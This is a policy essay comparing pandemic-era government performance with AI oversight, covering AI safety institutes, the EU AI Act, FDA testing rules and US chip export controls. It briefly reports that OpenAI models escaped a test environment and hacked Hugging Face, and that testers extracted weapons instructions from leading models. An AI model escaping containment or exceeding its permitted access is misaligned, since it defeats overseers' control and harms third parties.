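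Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's regular annual budget, by ABC News' figures, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. It has over 100 technical employees, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including ways to get instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. In their published documents on recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISSI found. The companies write those documents, so the comparison is only a rough measure of which agency does better work.

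The institute also began, in 2023, as a taskforce that the British government explicitly modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with an outside investor, Ian Hogarth, in charge and access to the prime minister. Officials were copying something that had worked, so an argument that looks only at failures will miss this influence of the pandemic on AI governance.

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British bodies lack, but hiring has been its main problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act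 rules and new transparency requirements*. Forkast estimated that the office had about 165 staff that month, after another round of recruitment.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The figure of 165 covers the whole office, including people who work on other parts of the AI Act and on promoting AI in Europe, so it isn't comparable with that target.

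### Whether agencies carried out earlier AI orders

The most direct evidence about American agencies is how they have responded to earlier orders on AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford examined three of these: the AI in Government Act and two executive orders from President Trump's first term. They listed 45 requirements, searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one, and could verify fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies had not published the required list of their own uses of AI, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning. In an earlier version of the study, 88% of the agencies examined had not published a plan setting out their legal authority to regulate AI.

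Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true rate of compliance was probably higher. Even so, the low compliance is worse news for AI governance than any of the skill scores. The tasks were mostly paperwork, involved no emergency or scientific difficulty, and fell to agencies across the government. An agency that runs machine-learning systems can presumably list them, so neglect explains the result better than inability does.

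Later audits found improvement. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had submitted lists of their AI uses, though most of the lists had gaps or errors. In September 2024 it checked 13 management and hiring requirements from President Biden's executive order on AI and found that agencies had met them all. These requirements, such as issuing guidance and setting up councils, were easier than regulating a frontier model. But the order set short deadlines, and the White House closely watched whether agencies met them. The agencies had hardly changed since the Stanford study, but they performed much better when the president's staff cared about the result. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

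## Rulemaking and licensing

Pandemic response involved regulation as well as fast operations such as making tests, and some of that regulation went badly. The FDA's licensing held back coronavirus tests in February 2020, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the most ambitious federal rule of the pandemic. These cases are stronger evidence about AI rules than failures in operations are.

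### The FDA and laboratories' own tests

Certified American laboratories could normally develop a test and use it on their own patients. The FDA said it had the authority to regulate these tests but mostly didn't use it. On 4 February 2020 the health secretary allowed the FDA to issue emergency use authorisations, which were meant to speed things up by letting it clear products on weaker evidence than usual. The FDA then expected every coronavirus test to have one, including tests that laboratories made for themselves, which added a step those laboratories didn't normally face.

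The FDA authorised the CDC's test that same day, one day after receiving the complete application. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that no other test had authorisation until 29 February. On 10 February the CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with its kit, and two days later the number was 26. The FDA dealt with test developers and not with the laboratories using the tests, so it assumed that dozens of laboratories were still testing until the CDC told it on 21 February that only seven were. An FDA official inspected the CDC's laboratories and concluded that the design was sound and that contamination had caused the trouble. The CDC's scientists later found that contamination had caused only one of the two faults and that the other was in the design.

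The University of Washington had been working on its own test since mid-January. *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moran, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) reports that the university pressed Congress to let laboratories start testing before they had authorisation. On 24 February the public health laboratories' association wrote to the FDA, asking it to let some of the association's members use their own tests. Such letters also showed the FDA that many laboratories did not know they could apply for authorisation. Yudkowsky's complaint that the FDA banned hospitals from running their own tests is therefore a little too strong, although for most of February the effect was much the same.

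The FDA relented on 29 February and let laboratories qualified for complex work start testing as soon as they had validated their test and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to submit a full application. The University of Washington finished its validation over one weekend and began testing in the first week of March. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had used the new policy. In August 2020 the health department stopped requiring applications for tests that laboratories developed themselves.

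The requirement explains only part of the lost month. Developers also lacked samples of the virus to check their tests against. Of the 226 who told the inspector general they had tried to get such material, 173 found it at least somewhat difficult. The University of Washington had no suitable material until patients appeared in Seattle in the last week of February, so the FDA's rule alone probably delayed that laboratory by days rather than weeks. Other laboratories lost time because they had never dealt with the FDA, according to *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022*. The FDA's worst mistake was arguably relying on a single test without a plan for its failure.

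Relaxing the rule also had a downside. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications for laboratory-made tests. It was even more lenient with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. From 16 March, developers could sell these without authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some falsely advertised as able to diagnose a current infection. The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May and had removed 167 antibody tests from its permitted list by November.

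Within about three months, the FDA had been too strict with one kind of test and too lax with another. MedTech Dive reported that the Government Accountability Office's main recommendation was for the agency to have a defined policy on when to waive its requirements.

### Why officials fear a bad approval more than a delay

If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress can summon the officials responsible, but if it approves a useful drug two years late, most of the people who died waiting never knew the drug would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

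The FDA's powers grew out of visible disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how a liquid medicine made with an ingredient of antifreeze killed more than 100 people in 1937. A year later, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked. It extended the time the FDA had to refuse a drug from 60 days to 180. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who had held thalidomide back, though officials rarely receive such recognition for prompt approvals.

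Let p be the chance that a product is harmful, H the damage from approving a harmful one, and D the loss from holding back a good one. The public gains from approval when p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, that is, when p is below D ÷ (D + H). If officials feel the blame for a bad approval k times as heavily as the blame for a delay, they approve only when p is below D ÷ (D + kH). The table uses invented values for D and H, with k set at 10.

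| Product | D | H | Highest risk the public should accept | Highest risk officials accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test needed in an outbreak | 3 | 1 | 75% | 23% |
| A possibly catastrophic AI model | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.1% |

About 66% of the laboratory tests in the FDA's later analysis had problems. On these numbers, the public would still have been better off with such tests, but cautious officials would have refused them. Many of the problems were probably fixable, which strengthens the case for allowing the tests. With the AI model, the same caution changes the decision only when the risk is between 0.1% and 1%. Many useful models could fall in that range, and no existing test can distinguish a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe from a 1% chance. But if H is really that large, wrongly refusing a model does less harm than wrongly approving one.

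### The workplace vaccine-or-test rule

In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to make sure their staff were either vaccinated or tested weekly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, published the rule on 5 November. It covered employers with at least 100 staff, about 84 million workers. Unvaccinated workers who chose testing would also have to wear masks. OSHA expected the rule to prevent more than 6,500 deaths in six months.

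The rule took two months from announcement to publication, whereas the Government Accountability Office had found in 2012 that OSHA's standards took more than seven years on average. The agency saved time by using its power to issue emergency standards without the usual consultation, but this left the rule vulnerable to legal challenge. OSHA had used the power only nine times before COVID-19. Opponents challenged six of those emergency standards in court, and judges fully upheld only one.

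A federal appeals court suspended OSHA's workplace COVID-19 rule within days, another reinstated it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three on 13 January 2022. The majority held that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, whereas people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. It also held that a power of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress. On the same day, the court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that take federal money, by five votes to four, because it found that Congress had authorised such conditions on funding. OSHA withdrew its own rule later that month.

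OSHA's officials wrote a detailed rule quickly, but they lacked a statute that clearly covered what the president wanted. An agency that tried to license AI models under an old law could face the same objection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing scheme for frontier AI would be constitutional and takes the aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as its models. But Congress explicitly gave those regulators licensing powers, and it has passed no such law for AI.

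### Whether an AI licensing body would err the same way

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that AI models should be released only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Fortune (2026) reported. *Certified Safe* had already described how such a system might work, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The regulator would allow deployment only if the model passed, and would attach conditions.

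The case for caution is that the FDA's habits suit the licensing of frontier models better than they suited the pandemic response in February 2020. Delaying a needed test let the virus spread undetected, whereas delaying a frontier model mostly means lost sales for its developer and a wait of some months for users to get a better product. *Certified Safe* adds that there are few models to license, because training one is so expensive. It also cites aviation, where accidents on American commercial flights killed only two people between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year.

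The best-supported objection is that strict regulators can be strict about the wrong things. Until February 2020 the FDA made developers submit emergency applications on paper, and that month it had to learn from the news media how few laboratories were testing. An AI licensing body would also have to rely on what it could measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites training computation as a measure that once identified the riskiest models but has since become less reliable. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that hacking ability is relatively easy to test, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, while tests for help with biological weapons are much more contested. A regulator might therefore examine hacking closely and approve a model that is dangerous in some other way.

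The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act applied, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

An AI regulator's incentives could also differ from the FDA's. A patient who would have benefited from an earlier drug approval seldom finds out, but an AI company knows what each week of delay costs it, and its customers notice when a model disappears. The American government came close to licensing models in June 2026, and the harm from delay was obvious at once. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos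 and Fable models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Kahn (2026) reported that the company switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The government worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to the whole industry would in effect stop new model releases (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The department allowed a limited release to trusted partners in late June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. The FDA relaxed its requirement for laboratory tests after 25 days, in an emergency where delay was much more dangerous.

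In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes the FDA's approach but points out that the FDA at least works from an established process and technical criteria. Nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous to release or what then made it safe enough. His criticism of the secrecy is convincing, because a company can't work towards a standard it has never seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials lifted the controls because the danger had passed or because of commercial pressure.

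Mistaken approvals are also easier to reverse for some AI models than for drugs. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. Anthropic withdrew two models in an evening because they ran on computers it controlled. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can get the copies back. A sensible licensing body would therefore be much stricter about publishing weights than about offering a model online, and an FDA-style fear of bad approvals would do the most good in decisions about publishing weights.

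### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while governments and members of the European Parliament were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models and reached agreement in December 2023.

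| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
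| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

An amendment that became law in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk AI by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for products. If the new dates hold, the rules on hiring and credit will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. That is a poor record, but these rules cover uses of AI in particular settings. The duties on makers of frontier models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on the date set in the original Act.

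The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (TIC's en la Web, 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*) and covered the safety of the most advanced models and compliance with copyright and transparency rules. In September a Commission spokesman said that it could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for such a remark to be made in connection with actual incidents.

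By early December there were no reports of a fine or a recall. Three months of requests is too short to judge enforcement, since regulators need evidence before they can punish anyone. The Hugging Face case is more worrying. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the hack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

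### American orders, state laws and the accord

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 consisted mostly of instructions to government departments. Its main requirement for companies, imposed under a Cold War law on defence production, was that developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no model had reached by August 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

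A May draft of Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House called off the signing because Trump feared the order would weaken American companies against Chinese ones. The final version cut the period to 30 days. Review was voluntary in both versions, but only the final one expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

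The states have moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of that advice. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul negotiated weaker terms before signing the final version in March 2026. Its penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations, but the state cannot enforce them before January 2027.

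The newest federal measure is the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

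The accord contained no deadlines, and the White House did not publish any until 3 December. Besides the deadlines for safety teams, auditors and internal standards, Stan lists two others. By 31 December each company is to announce a timetable for its technical safety controls, and by 31 January 2027 it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and the accord has no penalty for missing it.

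| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Information requests sent; no fine reported |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Not yet | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Partly, through reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Voluntary testing |
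| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | In force; no penalty reported |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not in force |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December |

### Incompetence, lobbying or choice

Europe delayed its high-risk rules for several reasons. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, a task due the previous August. Naming an office is not difficult, so this looks like neglect. Large European companies had lobbied for a pause, and according to the New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises, fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act. The late standards gave governments a respectable reason for a delay that many already wanted. They could have kept the dates and accepted a messy first year,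 as they did with the duties on general-purpose models, so the postponement was mostly a choice, though poor preparation made it easier.

Washington's lack of compulsory review is almost entirely a matter of choice. The administration had a text with a 90-day review ready in May and withdrew it for reasons it stated openly. Just Security argues that the order's plan for measuring hacking ability removes the main technical obstacle to compulsory review in that area, leaving "a political choice". The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic also shows that officials can stop a model within a day when they want to. But writing a letter takes much less skill than running a licensing system with published standards and appeals, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington could run one well.

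The US federal government has hardly tried to make binding rules for frontier AI developers, while the European Union and California have tried and succeeded. The record so far therefore fits a lack of effort better than the incompetence that the argument from COVID-19 predicts. A pessimist can fairly answer that the absence of rules leaves people unprotected whatever the reason, but a government can change its mind much faster than it can build an agency. The administration that revoked the reporting duty in January 2025 was setting up pre-release tests by June 2026. If it later makes them compulsory, it will need people with experience in judging applications. Even the FDA, which had been judging them for more than 80 years, had to reverse its own rules twice in the spring of 2020.

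## Export controls on AI chips

The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, but since October 2022 it has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Chip controls are therefore the longest test so far of whether American officials can run binding rules on frontier AI. It is a fairly easy test, because BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that judges the applications, had already been licensing exports for decades. Some commenters on Soares's post expected governments to do better on AI where they could use familiar tools such as sanctions, and export licences are a very familiar tool.

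### How the controls work

Sastry and colleagues give two more reasons why controls suit chips, besides their physical form and concentrated supply chain. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. It measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The 2022 rule covered chips that reached a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992,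 and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The exporter applies for the licence, and BIS reviews the application with other departments. For some destinations the review starts from a "presumption of denial", meaning officials will normally refuse. For others they decide case by case. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies it considers risky, and anyone supplying a listed company needs a licence for every item covered by US export rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides which companies go on the list.

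BIS posts export control officers abroad to find out where chips end up. They visit buyers and check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The officers have no police powers in the host country, so they need its cooperation.

### Redesigned chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls, which also covered equipment for making advanced chips. It was an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public has commented on it. Nvidia could still legally sell modified chips to Chinese customers. Within about a month it was offering them the A800, an A100 with slower links to other chips, and in 2023 it modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way and sold it as the H800.

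| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | From 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | From late 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | From 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | From late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | From April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | From its launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

A year after the A800 appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with a revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision dropped the link-speed condition and added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not escape the rule by selling several smaller chips in place of a big one. BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity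 List (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

Nvidia then designed the H20. Chips of its density required a licence if their TPP was 2,400 or more, and the H20's was 2,368, 1.3% below the threshold. It was much slower than an H100 at training models, but it had very fast memory, which matters a lot when a finished model is answering users. Nvidia could therefore reduce TPP to avoid the licence requirement and still have a useful product. The H20 needed no licence for well over a year.

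Chip designers posed a similar problem, because they could order a chip from a factory without admitting how powerful it was. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a check in which an approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors on the final chip. The check is sensible because it doesn't depend on the designer's word.

### The 2025 reversals

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. The rule also covered the weights of some closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and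 not enforce it.

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule caused confusion. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement into a section of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would mostly not enforce. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, but said data centres could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. According to Quartz (2026), the answer mattered because Chinese AI companies had operations in countries such as Malaysia. The FDA had also failed to make its rules clear to laboratories in February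 2020, but the confusion over chips lasted more than a year.

Policy on the H20 changed twice in four months. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July Nvidia said the administration had assured it that licences would be granted, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales could go ahead. Weeks later, Maritime Professional reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had still not issued one. Another rule, extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year during a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

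In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The new ceiling is a TPP of 21,000, just above that of the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, so BIS seems to have set the limit to include products already on sale. The seller has to show that exports will not delay American orders and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples before shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

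After the January rule, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for an H200 in Shanghai but faced a presumption of denial for the same chip in Malaysia.

### Renting chips, and the position in late 2026

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could often rent time on one in another country. BIS asked for comments on this gap in October 2023 but did not issue a rule to close it until 16 November 2026. The rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Sellers also need additional licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The 132-page rule gives companies with pending sales 90 days to get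 the new licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

BIS issued this rule without first consulting the public, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. Congress passed that act four years before the first chip rule, and it gave BIS the clear authority that OSHA lacked for its vaccine-or-test rule.

### Staff, licences and officers abroad

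The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Much of the recent funding went to enforcing controls against Russia and to a new office for supply-chain security. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last made a bureau-wide plan in 2016. Lewis blamed the same short-term planning for weakness across the federal government, which makes it one of the better candidates for a shared cause of weakness in pandemic response and AI governance.

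President Trump requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), but the bureau received $235 million. It has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. That would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who would help judge licence applications and testify in court, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

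In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad to check every kind of controlled export. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that it had 25 by the time of the 2027 request and wanted more than 65. Doubling the number in about a year is progress, but 25 officers cannot visit many data centres.

Licensing slowed as the rules multiplied. In fiscal 2023, BIS took 38 days on average and refused 2% of 37,943 applications, Marine Link reported. In 2025 the average was 62 days, and BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications than in 2023, according to official figures cited by the US-China Business Council (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* puts the average for the first half of 2025 at 76 days, which suggests some recovery later in the year. According to the same article, the delays are why Nvidia had not sold a single H200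 to China months after the White House cleared the sales.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, twice the legal benchmark of 90. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. But the official average may understate the delays. If it counts only completed applications, one that has been pending for two years doesn't raise it. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

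BIS says it has become stricter. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that officials used to rubber-stamp licences. A refusal rate of 2% is only weak evidence for his claim, because exporters rarely apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. BIS made the same assumption in its H200 rule when it predicted 100 more applications a year once the presumption of denial had gone. More careful review would also not explain why nearly a fifth of the staff had turned over, as Transport Topics reported in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* in the spring of 2026.

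### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This uncertainty makes it hard for BIS to tell whether enforcement is improving.

The largest known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years. If the figure is right, the chips were worth about 32 times BIS's annual budget and, at an assumed $30,000 each, numbered 250,000. The allegation remains unproven.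 Singapore's police found no offence there but are still investigating, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026).

BIS noticed Megaspeed early and began investigating it in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not supply. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

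BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the trade representative had wanted the listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen". President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The listing came within two weeks of the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which followed scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. If Nvidia kept to its own ban, the delay did less harm than one might expect from its length, but that ban did not bind other suppliers.

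Prosecutors have been more active. The joint statement lists 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. It also claims an eighteen-fold rise in fines compared with the Biden years. That figure covers all export cases, however, and a few very large settlements could account for most of the increase.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

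Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on high-end chips, never money. Chinese companies have also paid heavily for computing power abroad. Rogelberg describes a $7 billion deal in which the American company Oracle was to lease 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Tencent. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. If he was right, this one deal involved at least half as many chips as Huawei could make in a year, and Nvidia's were faster. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that much to rent chips abroad if they could easily buy what they needed at home.

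The same deal is also evidence for the other side, because it shows how a company could get computing power without importing chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it widely known, on 2,048 H800s, which it could buy legally until the 2023 revision. Shortages can also push companies to use each chip more efficiently and to develop their own suppliers. Sastry and colleagues list more efficient algorithms and the decoupling of supply chains among the ways controls on computing can become less effective.

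The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. There is no comparable case in which China could buy chips freely, and chips bought before the controls stay in use for years. The effect of strict controls can't be inferred from the record either, because China could legally buy redesigned chips for most of the period and rent better ones for nearly all of it.

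### The pandemic comparison, task by task

| Task | Pandemic response | Chip controls | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | OSHA's workplace rule failed in court | A 2018 statute lets BIS issue rules without prior consultation | Weak; BIS was better placed |
| Reaching those who must comply | Whole populations had to change how they lived | A few chip designers, then a longer chain of resellers and data centres | Weak at the factory, stronger after the sale |
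| Staffing | The CDC's test laboratory had too few people | High turnover in licensing and 25 officers abroad | Strong |
| Information | Officials could not see where the virus was spreading | Estimates of smuggled chips vary more than tenfold | Strong |
| Correcting mistakes | The FDA took 25 days to relax its rule on laboratories' tests | One year for the A800, three for rented chips | Strong |
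| Opposition | The virus mutated by chance | Companies and smugglers adapt on purpose | Weak; harder for AI |
| Changes of policy | Officials reversed the mask advice after misreading evidence | Officials traded restrictions against relations with China | Weak |

The biggest advantage chip controls have over pandemic rules is the small number of manufacturers. British ministers needed tens of millions of people to stay at home, and police could not watch them all. BIS can stop most direct sales with letters to two or three companies, and Nvidia generally obeyed the letter of the rules. But a company can obey the rules and still undermine them by designing chips that stay just within the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. The advantage also shrinks after the first sale, because chips pass through server makers, resellers and rental companies in several countries. Like contact tracers looking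 for infected people, BIS has to find the dishonest buyers among them, but it also has to contend with records that smugglers have forged.

The late corrections took more days than those of 2020, but AI capability grows more slowly than an outbreak. At METR's faster rate, capability doubles every 131 days, so it would have doubled fewer than three times in the year BIS took to deal with the A800. Infections that double every three days would double more than eight times in the 25 days the FDA took. The gap in controls on rented chips lasted 1,126 days, which is also long enough for capability to double more than eight times. Relative to the growth of the problem, BIS was therefore quicker than the FDA on redesigned chips and about as slow on rented ones.

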